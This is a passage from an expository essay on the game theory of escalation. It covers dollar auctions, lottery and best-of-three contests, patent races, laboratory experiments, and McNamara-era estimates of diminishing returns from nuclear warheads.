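| Nearly equal | 427 and 122 | 3.2% | 61.8% |
| Unequal | 427 and 122 | 8.6% | 32.9% |
| Unequal | 305 and 244 | 45.4% | 8.1% |

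The second row most closely matches the case of a state that holds much more than its strength would win. Players who stood to receive 427 points almost never chose to fight, while most of their partners did. However, neither player owned any of the prize beforehand, so the experiment does not show whether people behave differently when they already hold a large share.

In the second row, weaker players who fought could expect only about 108 points, although accepting would have given them 122. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some of them cared about their position relative to the other player and gave up expected points for a chance to come out ahead. In the last row, more than half of the stronger players accepted 305 points, although they could expect about 332 from fighting. Players rejected offers more often when their share was small for their strength, but p − c > q did not reliably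 predict when they would fight.

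## Opening with a large bid to end the bidding

A state with no garrison, no extra wealth and no larger share of the province can still try to get ahead by moving first and committing a large force at once. Its rival may then decide that responding isn't worth it. Game theorists have studied this kind of opening mainly through the dollar auction, Shubik's game in which people bid for a dollar bill and both the winner and the runner-up pay their bids.

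### Why each bid can look worthwhile

Suppose A and B take turns bidding in multiples of five cents. A has bid 5 cents and B has bid 10. A can stop and lose 5 cents, or spend another 10 cents to reach 15 and perhaps win the dollar. The extra 10 cents is a good bet if there is more than a 10 percent chance that B will stop. B then faces the same choice, and it recurs at every later stage because neither bidder can get back what it has already bid.

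The reasoning still applies when the bids reach the value of the prize. In Conversable Economist's example, A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if it bids $1.05 and B gives up.

### Working back from the budget

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that when two rational bidders have the same known budget, the first makes a single bid of less than a dollar and the other does not bid. The proof assumes that they cannot collude or make threats, and that each bids only when bidding would leave it better off.

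Suppose each bidder has $2.50, or 50 nickels. The dollar is worth 20 nickels, so the largest raise worth making is 19 nickels. The argument starts from the highest possible bid and works down.

- A bid of 50 wins, because the rival cannot beat it.
- A bid of 31 also wins. The rival has bid at most 30, so going to 50 would cost it at least 20 more. If it bid less than 50, the first bidder would go to 50 for another 19 and win.
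- A bid of 12 wins for the same reason. The rival has bid at most 11, so reaching 31 would cost it at least 20 more. If it bid less than 31, the first bidder would go to 31.

A therefore opens with 12 nickels, or 60 cents, and gains 40 cents. In general, if the prize is worth s bidding units and each budget is b units, the opening bid is

((b − 1) mod (s − 1)) + 1

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. Here, 49 divided by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12.

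If A opened with 55 cents, B could bid 60. A would then have to bid $1.55 to win, which would cost another dollar, so A would give up and lose its 55 cents. An opening bid of 65 cents would win, but it would cost a nickel more than necessary.

An opening bid of 60 cents keeps B out only because A can bid again. If A had just one bid, B could take the dollar for 65 cents, so A would have to open with 95 cents to keep B out. When A can bid again, B expects A to answer 65 cents with $1.55, because A would willingly pay another 95 cents to win a dollar.

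The opening bid deters B because A would still gain by escalating if B replied. If the bid succeeds, A stops because B doesn't reply. A large garrison works differently, since its owner may have little to gain from adding force even if the rival fights.

### How much a nickel matters

The right opening bid depends on the exact budgets. In this table, A moves first and both players bid for a dollar in nickels.

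| A's budget | B's budget | A's opening bid |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.50 | 60 cents |
| $2.55 | $2.55 | 65 cents |
| $2.85 | $2.85 | 95 cents |
| $2.90 | $2.90 | 5 cents |
| $2.55 | $2.50 | 5 cents |
| $2.50 | $2.55 | 95 cents |

The first four rows come from O'Neill's formula, and the last two apply the same backward reasoning to unequal budgets. If A has a nickel more than B, A can beat any worthwhile raise by a nickel, so B has no reason to answer even a bid of 5 cents. If B has the extra nickel, A has to open high enough that B would need to pay a full dollar to beat it. The opening bid also depends on the bidding unit. If each player has $2.50, it is 52 cents when they bid in pennies and 70 cents when they bid in dimes.

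A small mistake about budgets can be expensive. Suppose A has $2.50 and thinks B has the same, but B has $2.55 and assumes A knows this. A opens with 60 cents, and B replies with 65. A bids $1.55, expecting B to stop, but B bids $1.60. A then bids its whole $2.50, and B wins with $2.55, so together they pay $5.05 for a dollar. After the first two bids, each bidder raises its own bid by 95 cents at a time, expecting each raise to be the last it needs.

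In *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder*, Garg (2026) finds a similar sensitivity in the strategist Herman Kahn's picture of a crisis as a ladder leading to nuclear war. In Garg's model, two sides take turns, each must climb 1 to m rungs per turn, and the side that reaches the nuclear threshold loses. If the threshold is N rungs away, the side that moves first loses against best play exactly when dividing N by m + 1 leaves a remainder of 1.

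Suppose a ladder has ten rungs and each side can climb one or two per move. The second side answers one rung with two and two with one, so each round uses up three rungs. The first side faces ten rungs, then seven, four and one, and has to cross the threshold. With eleven rungs, it could climb one and leave its rival facing ten. Adding an intermediate step to the ladder can therefore help or hurt the side that moves first. The winning bids of 12, 31 and 50 in the dollar auction follow a similar pattern, with a gap of 19 instead of three.

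Garg's model requires players to keep escalating and leaves out costs and prizes, so it can show who would have to cross the threshold if a crisis continued, but not whether either side would gain by stopping.

### When bidding against each other is rational

Later models relaxed O'Neill's assumptions and found that rational players may escalate. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, confirmed that rational players should not bid against each other in the original game. But in a more general model, Leininger found equilibria in which both bidders are firm at first, then become conciliatory and finish in a draw at the same level of commitment. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, attribute this escalation to mixed strategies, in which players choose randomly between bids.

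O'Neill's bidders also know how strong their rivals are. Demange (1992) proved in *Rational Escalation* that when bidders are uncertain about their rivals' strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. On this account, they bid against each other mainly to find out who is stronger.

Without a budget limit, bidders have no last bid to reason back from. Lescanne and Perrinel (2018), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, find one equilibrium in which A always bids and B always stops, and another in which they swap roles. Both always stopping is not an equilibrium, because either could then take the dollar for a nickel. They conclude that a bidder who expects the other to stop is rational to continue. But if both continue, each is wrong about the other, so a long bidding war still depends on mistaken beliefs.

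Players may also be unsure of their own potential gain. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation in which each party decides how far to escalate before conceding. Meanwhile, the risk of a disaster that would leave both with nothing grows. A party that concedes before a disaster receives 1, and its rival receives 1 plus the benefit of prevailing. Each party has a private estimate of its own benefit. The paper's formulas give these results when all estimates within the range are equally likely.

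| Range of each party's estimated benefit | Chance that someone concedes before disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 84% |
| 0 to 1 | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 79% |

The first two ranges have the same average, but the wider one represents better information. Parties that learn they have little to gain concede sooner, while those that learn they have a lot to gain hold out longer. The early concessions matter more because a single concession ends the confrontation. In the third row the stakes are twice as high as in the second, and both parties hold out longer. If the parties start out unequal, better information for only one of them can make disaster more likely.

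### Unequal bidders and large jumps

Bidders may also value the prize differently or have very different budgets. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) compares auctions that limit each raise to one unit with auctions that allow larger jumps. Leininger had published most of its main results in 1991.

If raises are limited to one unit and at least one budget is finite, the bidder with the larger budget wins, however little it values the prize. It can always stay in longer, so its rival gives up at the start. If budgets are unlimited and raises are still limited to one unit, there are many equilibria, including some in which the bidder that values the prize less is certain to win.

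The option to make jump bids helps the bidder who values the prize more. If budgets are unlimited and the valuations differ by at least one unit, that bidder wins and pays at most one unit. The bidder never has to make a large bid, because the rival knows that one is possible.

When budgets are finite, the outcome usually depends on the smaller of each bidder's budget and valuation, and the bidder with the higher amount wins. Moving first can reverse this. Suppose bids are in whole units, A values the prize at 10.5 and has a budget of 20, and B values it at 13.5 and has a budget of 15. B would usually win. But if A opens with 6, B would be willing to bid at most 13, and A could then jump to 16, beyond B's budget, at a further cost of 10. B foresees this and stays out. An opening bid of 3 or 4 is enough, depending on how the auction settles ties. If B moved first, it could win by opening with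 11.

An opening bid can also reveal how much the bidder wants the prize. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each bidder knows only its own, and budgets are unlimited. In an equilibrium that Dekel and colleagues describe, a bidder with valuation v opens with v²/200. If A values the prize at 80, it opens with 32, and B can work out A's valuation from that bid. B gives up if its own valuation is below 80. Otherwise B bids 80, and A gives up and loses its 32. A's opening bid therefore ends the contest 80 percent of the time, although B could afford to beat it. Dekel and colleagues caution that there may be other equilibria.

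### A third bidder

*Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022) assumes that bidders have no budget limits and that each new bid is one step above the leading bid, so no opening bid can end the bidding.

When the prize is a dollar and bids rise in nickel steps, one equilibrium has only two active bidders, and the one who is behind raises 90 percent of the time. If the leading bid is 10 cents, the price has about a 14 percent chance of passing a dollar, even though both bidders are rational. Not counting what they have already bid, the leader expects to gain 10 cents and the other bidder nothing.

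A third bidder can slow the escalation. With two bidders, the one behind loses as soon as it fails to raise, but with three, the second bidder can wait and let the third raise instead. In one equilibrium, the second bidder pauses once the third has fallen 15 cents behind the leader. The third then overtakes the leader about 22 percent of the time, and otherwise the auction ends. If the three start 5 cents apart, the equilibrium equations imply that the leader expects to gain 20 cents from then on, the second bidder about 39 and the third between 2 and 3. Together they expect about 62 cents, compared with 10 cents when two compete.

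*Dynamic Escalation in Multiplayer Rivalries* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2018) extends this to larger groups. If ten active bidders start one nickel apart, their expected total gain in one equilibrium is 50 cents. These results require the bidders to settle on the right equilibrium, because the wasteful one with two active bidders is always possible too.

### Moving first in a lottery contest

In a lottery contest, unlike in the dollar auction, the lower bidder can still win, so a large opening bid may leave the rival with a good reason to respond. In 1987, the economist Avinash Dixit found that a favourite who can commit first invests more than it would if both sides chose at once, while an underdog who can commit first invests less.

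In the province example, suppose A sends its brigades first, B sees them and decides how many to send, and neither can send more. If A values the province at vA and B values it at vB, A does best to send vA²/(4vB) or vB brigades, whichever is fewer.

| Value to A and B | Brigades from A and B if they choose at once | Brigades from A and B if A moves first | A's chance if they choose at once | A's chance if it moves first |
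|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 and 100 | 36 and 24 | 56 and 19 | 60% | 75% |
| 200 and 100 | 44 and 22 | 100 and 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 100 and 200 | 22 and 44 | 12.5 and 37.5 | 33% | 25% |

When A is the favourite, B sends fewer brigades as A sends more, so A gains by adding brigades. When A is the underdog, B would respond to extra brigades by sending more of its own, so A holds back. Holding back lowers A's chance of winning, but both sides send fewer brigades and are better off overall. With equal stakes, B's reply barely changes if A sends slightly more or fewer than 25 brigades, and A gains nothing by moving first.

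If both sides valued the province at 100, opening with 60 brigades would therefore be a mistake for A. B would respond as it does to a garrison of 60, so A would again have a 77 percent chance of winning, but this time it would have to pay for the brigades. A's expected gain would be about 17, compared with 25 if it had sent only 25 brigades.

The second row also separates deterrence from diminishing returns. With B's force fixed at 19, A's last brigade returns only about half its cost. A sends it anyway because B then replies with a smaller force. If A could withdraw brigades after B replied, it would want to, and B would take the large opening force less seriously.

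### Dollar auctions with real bidders

In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike auctioned ten Swiss francs to groups of four. Anyone could bid at any time, and the auction ended when a timer ran out without a higher bid. In one group, two students raised their bids past ten francs in small steps and finished at 22 and 21.50. The experiment had several variations, with seven groups in each.

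| Bidders | Groups with a top bid above ten francs |
|---|---|
| Students, first auction | 6 of 7 |
| Executives, first auction | 4 of 7 |
| Students who had first played an auction in which only the winner pays | 5 of 7 |
| Students who first set themselves a limit | 5 of 7 |
| Students who first saw earlier groups' results | 1 of 7 |
| Students, second auction | 1 of 7 |
| Executives, second auction | 3 of 7 |

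Hafenbrädl and Woike calculate that O'Neill's formula would give an opening bid of 8.75 francs if each student's budget was the 38 francs they expected to earn in the session. As far as they can tell, no player in their own or other published experiments has used this strategy. The students would have found it hard to use, since they had no definite budget, did not take turns and each faced three rivals.

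Experience does not always help. The management scholar Keith Murnighan auctioned a $20 bill to an executive MBA class, and the top bid was $54. In a second auction with the same class, the bidding reached $2,000. Murnighan had raised the minimum step from $1 to $50 along the way and did not make the winner pay in full, so the bidders may not have taken the later bids seriously.

Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute the overbidding to competitive arousal, an excited state that makes winning matter more than money and that people do not foresee when they are calm. In support of this, 11 of the 28 students who set themselves a limit exceeded it, and one auction reached 111 francs. In an online version, people who reported feeling more excited or determined also bid more, although they were reporting these feelings after the auction. A simple failure to think ahead seems less likely, because asking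 online bidders to imagine the point at which both sides start to lose money did not significantly reduce their bids.

Some bidders may also want their rivals to lose. Waniek and colleagues analyse bidders who care at least as much about hurting the other as about their own profit. With $2.50 each and a dollar at stake, both keep bidding until one pays $2.50 and the other pays $1.50. When spite is milder, a single opening bid usually still ends the auction, as in O'Neill's analysis. One of Hafenbrädl and Woike's online participants described something like spite towards a computer: "I wanted to inflict financial damage to it".

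The largest online experiment had 1,001 participants and a prize of 50 cents. Among the 195 who played the basic dollar auction first, the average highest bid was 42 cents, 26 percent bid more than 50 cents, and 95 percent lost money. They could raise the bid by at most 10 cents at a time, and their computer opponent kept bidding until bids reached 110 cents, so no opening bid could have made it stop.

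## Whether the leader in a race eases off or presses on

A state can also get ahead by winning the early battles of a longer contest. Suppose A and B fight a best-of-three contest for a province worth 100 to each. They choose how many brigades to send to each battle. Each brigade costs 1 and can fight in only one battle, so winning the first battle gives A no extra force for the second, but it changes how much each side can gain by winning the second.

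### Working back from the last battle

If each side has won once, the third battle is an ordinary lottery contest for the whole province. Each sends 25 brigades, wins half the time and expects a net gain of 25.

If A leads 1–0, it gets 100 by winning the second battle and goes on to a third battle worth 25 by losing, so it has 75 at stake. B gets a place in the third battle if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has 25 at stake. By the formula for lottery contests with unequal valuations, A sends about 14 brigades and B about 5. A then expects about 67 from the rest of the contest and B less than 2. The first battle is therefore worth about 66 to each side, and each sends a quarter of that.

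| Score | A sends | B sends | A's chance of winning the battle | A's chance of winning the province |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 75% | 88% |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

After winning the first battle, A eases off slightly but still sends three times as many brigades as B. Winning the second battle would raise either side's chance of winning the province by 50 percentage points. A has more at stake because winning now would save it the 25 brigades it would send to a third battle, while B would have to send 25 more if it won.

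A also eases off only because B does, so this is a case of deterrence rather than saturation. If B kept sending 16 brigades, A's best reply would be about 19, more than it sent to the first battle.

A larger lead has a stronger effect. If the province goes to the first side to win three battles and A leads 2–0, A sends about 1.4 brigades and B fewer than 0.1. But if B wins the next battle, the score is 2–1, and A goes back to sending 14 and B to sending 5. At 2–2, each sends 25.

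In an all-pay auction, B gives up after a single loss. In a deciding battle, two equal sides would each send 50 brigades on average for an even chance at a prize worth 100, so neither expects a net gain. B therefore has no reason to fight the second battle to reach a deciding one, and A can win the second with a token force. All the serious fighting happens in the first battle, where each side sends 50 brigades on average. Over the whole contest, the two sides together send about 100 brigades, compared with about 64 under the lottery rule.

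### How general the discouragement effect is

Economists call B's retreat the discouragement effect. In the usual account, a weaker player gains less from effort and cuts back, which lets the stronger player cut back too. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that this account has no robust foundation in single-round contests.

Their objection is partly about what it means to make a contest more unequal. When two players value a prize at v1 and v2, total investment in a lottery contest is v1v2/(v1 + v2), or 50 if both valuations are 100. Raising one valuation to 200 increases both the inequality and total investment, which rises to about 67. If the valuations are 150 and 50 instead, total investment falls to 37.5. Drugov and Ryvkin also show that in many models a small advantage makes the stronger player work harder and the weaker one ease off.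 Studies of competitors facing a star have found mixed results, with rivals doing worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting and swimming.

This objection applies less to the best-of-three contest. At 1–0 the two stakes always add up to the value of the province, so A's lead raises its own stake and lowers B's by the same amount. If each side had 50 at stake, each would send 12.5 brigades. When A has 75 at stake and B has 25, the total falls from 25 brigades to about 19. The fall is entirely due to B, because A sends slightly more than 12.5.

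A prize for each battle can keep the laggard fighting. In the model of Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, the leader outspends the laggard in the second battle only if the prize for winning a battle, d, satisfies

d < mV/(2 − m)

where m is decisiveness and V is the value of the overall prize. Under the lottery rule, with m = 1 and V = 100, a battle prize of 25 narrows the second-battle forces to about 22 and 13. If luck matters more and m is 0.4, the same prize makes them equal, and a larger one would make the laggard spend more than the leader.

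### Tugs-of-war

In a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, so each defeat cancels an earlier victory. Political scientists have described relations between the United States and North Korea and the dispute over Jerusalem this way. Konrad and Kovenock solved a version in which each battle is an all-pay auction. The players spend heavily on the first battle and nothing afterwards, so whoever wins it wins the contest.

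*Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan, 2020) uses the lottery rule instead, with costs that rise with the square of effort. Both players then keep fighting until the end. If a player needs a three-battle lead to win, the paper's equations give these results, with starting effort set to 100.

| Leader's margin | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning the next battle |
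|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 110 | 70 | 61% |
| 2 | 93 | 37 | 71% |

The leader presses on after its first win and eases off when it is one battle from victory. The laggard cuts back at both stages, and by much more. But if losing carries a penalty, the laggard may have reason to keep fighting hard. Agastya and McAfee found two kinds of equilibrium in an all-pay version with such a penalty. In one, effort tends to rise as either side approaches victory. In the other, the two sides reach a standoff and stop fighting.

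The effort required when players are level also explains why the leader tries harder than the follower in Rasmusen's model, where a player can only be ahead, level or behind. Both players work hardest when they are level. The leader avoids that struggle by staying ahead, while a follower who catches up has to enter it. In the last period there is no later struggle to avoid, so leader and follower make the same effort.

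### Patent races

A firm in a patent race has to complete a series of research steps before its rivals do. Drew Fudenberg and co-authors showed in 1983 that even a tiny lead can end such a race. Suppose the patent is worth 100, each step costs 15, and a firm can complete at most one step a month. Firm A needs four more steps and firm B needs five. A will finish first if it keeps going, and it has good reason to, since its remaining steps cost 60 and the patent is worth 100. B would only lose money by staying in, so it drops out, and A can then work as slowly as it likes.

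This result depends on B being unable to overtake A. If a lucky discovery could put B ahead, B might stay in the race, and A would have to keep working. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1985 that a small lead could end a race. In their 1987 model, where progress is uncertain, the follower stays in the race but tends to fall further behind because the leader works harder.

### Gambles by the player behind

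Uncertain progress also gives the laggard a reason to take risks. Suppose B is 20 points behind with one move left. A safe move would gain 5 points. A gamble would have a 10% chance of gaining 30 points and a 90% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 6. B should gamble, because only the gamble gives it a chance of winning, and losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by 15.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) extends this logic to a race with no fixed end. Two players pay a running cost to stay in, and whoever is ahead may make the winning breakthrough at any moment. Each can make steady progress or try a risky method. The player behind always chooses the risky method, no matter how poor its average return, and drops out after falling far enough behind.

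When the laggard drops out depends on the size of the prize and how risky the method is. Suppose the leader makes the breakthrough at a rate of 0.45 a year, and the players discount the future by 5 percent a year. The risky method is as fast as the safe one on average, but the progress made in a year of work has a standard deviation of one year's progress. By Liu's equations, a laggard competing for a prize worth about 4.4 years of running costs drops out when it is about ten months behind. If the prize is worth 22 years of costs, it stays in until it is about 2.3 years behind. Halving the standard deviation halves both distances, and with no risky method available, the laggard drops out as soon as it is behind at all.

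The leader plays safe if the risky method is no faster on average. If the method is somewhat faster, the leader uses it only when the laggard is close to dropping out, in the hope of forcing it out. A large lead can therefore make the leader take more risks. The model has no extra penalty for a failed gamble, so it fits a research project better than a war in which a failed attack could destroy the attacker's army.

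### When the gap widens or closes

In the best-of-three contest, A had 75 at stake at 1–0 and B had 25. The difference of 50 equals the difference between their combined expected payoff if A won the second battle (100) and if B won it (50). In general, the leader has more at stake than the laggard when their combined expected payoff is higher if the leader stays ahead than if the laggard draws level.

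Budd, Harris and Vickers applied this idea in 1993 to two firms whose efforts gradually shift their relative positions. Suppose the leader earns 80 a year and the follower 10, but each would earn only 30 if they were level. The leader would lose 50 if the follower caught up, while the follower would gain only 20, so the leader tries harder and the gap tends to widen. If the firms instead earn 60 and 10 when apart and 45 each when level, the leader would lose only 15 and the follower would gain 35, so the gap tends to close. Firms also often spend the most on competing when they are level, which gives the leader another reason to stay ahead. Budd and co-authors found that several such effects can work against each other, so there is no general rule.

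### Whether a monopolist innovates

Economists have argued about a similar question since 1962, when Kenneth Arrow wrote that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention would partly replace profit the monopolist already earns. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist may have more to gain, because a rival could patent the invention if the monopolist doesn't.

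Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from its existing product and would earn 100 if it also held the patent on a new one. If a newcomer got the patent instead, the newcomer would earn 50 and the monopolist's profit would fall to 30.

| What happens if the firm does not get the patent | Monopolist's gain from the patent | Newcomer's gain from the patent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets it (Arrow) | 100 − 60 = 40 | 50 |
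| The other firm gets it (Gilbert and Newbery) | 100 − 30 = 70 | 50 |

Both arguments are correct under their own assumptions. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the monopolist outbids the newcomer because one firm alone earns more (100) than two competitors earn together (80). The monopolist may even buy a patent it does not intend to use.

Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty about who will succeed, and when, can restore Arrow's conclusion. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the newcomer would succeed with a chance of q if the monopolist did not. The monopolist's gain from getting the patent is then

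70q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 30q

This exceeds the newcomer's gain of 50 only if q is above one third. So the monopolist has more to gain than the newcomer when it faces a serious rival, and less when probably no one else would produce the invention.

If the invention would make the old product worthless, a successful newcomer would earn 100 and leave the monopolist with nothing. The monopolist's gain from inventing is then 40 + 60q, where q is the newcomer's chance of success, which is below 100 unless the newcomer is certain to succeed. In Reinganum's model, too, the monopolist invests less than the newcomer when the winner captures all or nearly all of the market. This kind of leader eases off because it keeps profiting from the old product until someone makes the discovery.

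### Best-of-three contests in the laboratory

Mago and colleagues note that the evidence on patent races is inconclusive and that most field studies are of sports, where effort is hard to measure. They ran best-of-three lottery contests with 108 students at Chapman University, each of whom played 20 contests against changing opponents. One version had a prize of 100 and no prizes for single rounds, as in the province example.

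In that version, theory predicts that each player spends 32 over the whole contest and that 75 percent of contests end in two rounds. The students spent 60.8 on average, and 61 percent of contests ended in two rounds. As predicted, the winner of the first round outspent the loser in the second. But losers raised their spending instead of cutting it sharply, and winners did not ease off. Students who had spent more in the first two rounds also spent more in the third, perhaps because their past spending influenced them or because some people bid high throughout.

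The experiment also tested whether winning itself makes people try harder. In a version where theory predicted equal effort in the second round, first-round winners spent 24.4 and losers 23.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Mago and colleagues conclude that winners responded to what was at stake rather than to a boost in confidence.

Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How success breeds success*, using a task that required skill. They had 438 students at two Australian universities type strings of characters backwards in a best-of-three contest for $20. Each second on the task cost a student half a cent. A student's chance of winning a round equalled their share of the strings the pair completed, so luck separated winners from losers who had performed equally well. Some versions replaced a round with the roll of a die.

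| Version | Extra strings typed in round two after winning round one | Increase in chance of winning round two |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds played | 4.0 | 20 points |
| Die decided round one | 0.9 | 5 points |
| Die decided round three | 2.7 | 8 points |
| Die decided round three, and students saw both first-round performances | 0.3 | 4 points |

The effects in the second and fourth rows are not statistically significant. In the second version, winners and losers still had different amounts at stake, but they learned nothing about their ability from the die. In the third, the stakes were equal, but a win was still a sign that a student was the stronger player. Descamps and colleagues conclude that early winners do better because they learn about their relative strength, and that the difference in stakes has no detectable effect.

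The evidence against an effect of stakes is weaker than the evidence that early success matters. The margins of error in the second and third rows overlap widely. Ten minutes of typing also cost only $3, so the leader had at most about $13 at stake and the laggard $7, not counting the unpleasantness of the work. That ratio is less than two to one, compared with three to one in the province example. The results of the two experiments are compatible, because players who only choose a number to bid have no skill to learn about.

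An early win may also make a leader more overconfident. In the model in *Success learning and overconfidence in elimination contests* (2026), this happens to an already overconfident newcomer who was unlikely to be highly able in the first place. Overconfidence can then raise the newcomer's effort and chance of winning.

### Larger leads in the laboratory

Laboratory tugs-of-war also last longer than the all-pay theory predicts. In *The tug-of-war in the laboratory* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2018), players often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Bids tended to rise as a contest went on. Increasing the winning margin reduced bids more than shrinking the prize did, although theory predicted equal reductions.

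*Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) provides the clearest test of whether leaders ease off. In the experiment, 96 students in Zurich competed in pairs over two periods. In each period, each student chose an effort between 0 and 55, and a computer added a random number to produce a score. In one version, the student with the higher total score won a single prize of 300 points. A lead from the first period therefore worked like an initial position in an escalation game, and theory predicts that both players cut back equally as the lead grows.

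Klein and Schmutzler compared leaders and laggards who had made the same first-period effort, so that the leaders were not simply the students who always worked harder. Their fitted equations give these results for students with average first-period effort.

| Lead after the first period | Predicted effort of both | Leader's actual effort | Laggard's actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 38 | 39 |
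| 40 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| 80 | 6 | 23 | 17 |

Leaders eased off as their lead grew, but much less than predicted. With a lead of 80 points, they still made nearly four times the predicted effort. This is stronger evidence for saturation than the experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which leaders hardly reacted to a large lead.

Many laggards were far from the average. In the second period, 24 percent made no effort and 23 percent made the maximum effort. Among the half who were further behind, about 40 percent gave up and slightly under 20 percent made the maximum effort. Among the half who were closer, fewer than 10 percent gave up and about 30 percent made the maximum effort. A leader who expects the average response may therefore face a rival who makes no effort or one who makes as much as possible.

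In another version, each period had its own prize of 150 points and the first-period score did not carry over, so the two players had the same incentives in the second period. Even so, laggards made about six units more effort in that period than leaders who had tried equally hard in the first. Klein and Schmutzler call this a revenge effect.

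## Diminishing returns in nuclear arsenals and computer security

In the early 1960s the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Its armed services wanted more, and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted to know when to stop. His staff estimated how much damage forces of different sizes could do. The return on extra warheads fell quickly because the Soviet Union had a limited number of large cities, not because the United States already had most of the weapons, as it would in a lottery contest.

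### Running out of cities

The estimates below come from *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a Department of Defense memorandum that McNamara wrote for President Johnson in 1964. They assume that each warhead has the explosive force of a million tons of TNT (one megaton), that the attacker tries to kill as many people as possible, and that the Soviet Union has few fallout shelters.

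| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed | Extra industry destroyed per 100 warheads added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 50 points |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 15 points |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 0.75 points |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 0.5 points |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 0.25 points |

The ten largest Soviet cities contained a quarter of the country's industry, and the next 90 contained another 39 percent. An attacker that hit the largest cities first would have to use each further warhead on a smaller one. Beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Deaths would level off more slowly than industrial damage because people were more spread out than factories. The 100 largest cities had 64 percent of the industry but only 24 percent of the population.

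Part of the early steepness came from how the Pentagon measured industry. Its first estimates gave extra weight to war industries, which were concentrated in a few places. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) dropped that weighting, which lowered the estimated industrial damage for attacks of every size.

Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked on such studies under McNamara, published similar estimates in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they put the damage from 100 warheads at 15 percent of the population and 59 percent of industry. Doubling the warheads to 200 raised these figures to 21 and 72 percent.

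### Choosing where to stop

Someone has to decide how much destruction is enough before a flattening curve can show where to stop. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that McNamara kept asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" The answer was a standard called assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack on American forces. In 1964 McNamara set the standard at destroying about a quarter of the Soviet population and more than two thirds of industry. He later lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

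By these estimates, 400 delivered warheads met either standard. Another 400 would have killed another 11 percent of the population but destroyed only 3 percent more of the industry. McNamara used this reasoning against a proposed new bomber that would have cost $8.9 billion to $11.5 billion. After a Soviet first strike, American missiles alone could kill 105 million people and destroy 78 percent of Soviet industry. Adding about 600 weapons carried by existing bombers would kill another 10 to 15 million people and raise industrial damage by one or two percentage points. For fiscal years 1967 to 1971, the services proposed spending $50.5 billion on nuclear war forces, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion.

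The curve measures destruction, but the purpose of the force was deterrence. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) collects the arguments about how the two are related. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophe. If so, extra warheads stop adding deterrence long before the force reaches 400.

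Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force, argued in the same year that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if they expected the United States to cease to exist while their own country recovered. To deter them, the United States would need to ensure that the balance of surviving people, industry and weapons did not favour the Soviet Union. On this view, the returns from adding weapons need not level off at any fixed arsenal size, because the balance changes whenever either side adds more.

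In 1964, Bundy had been closer to Brown's position. He accepted that diminishing returns applied to missiles, but wrote that American presidents had still sought superiority and found it valuable for peace. Boylan and colleagues also object that Soviet military writings contained nothing like the assured-destruction standard. This weakens the claim that both governments would recognise the same stopping point, although Soviet leaders could still be deterred without having a theory of deterrence.

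### Delivering 400 warheads after an attack

In a speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert by September 1967. He said that 400 of them would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population.

One reason for the difference is that the 400 had to reach their targets after a Soviet first strike. McNamara said in *Mutual Deterrence* that planners must assume the worst plausible case. If only half the weapons survived the strike and 80 percent of those worked, the United States would need 1,000 to deliver 400. The 1964 memorandum estimated that 540 Minuteman missiles, kept in underground silos, could attack about 150 Soviet cities. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities and used 300 of its own missiles against Minuteman, the same task would require 950.

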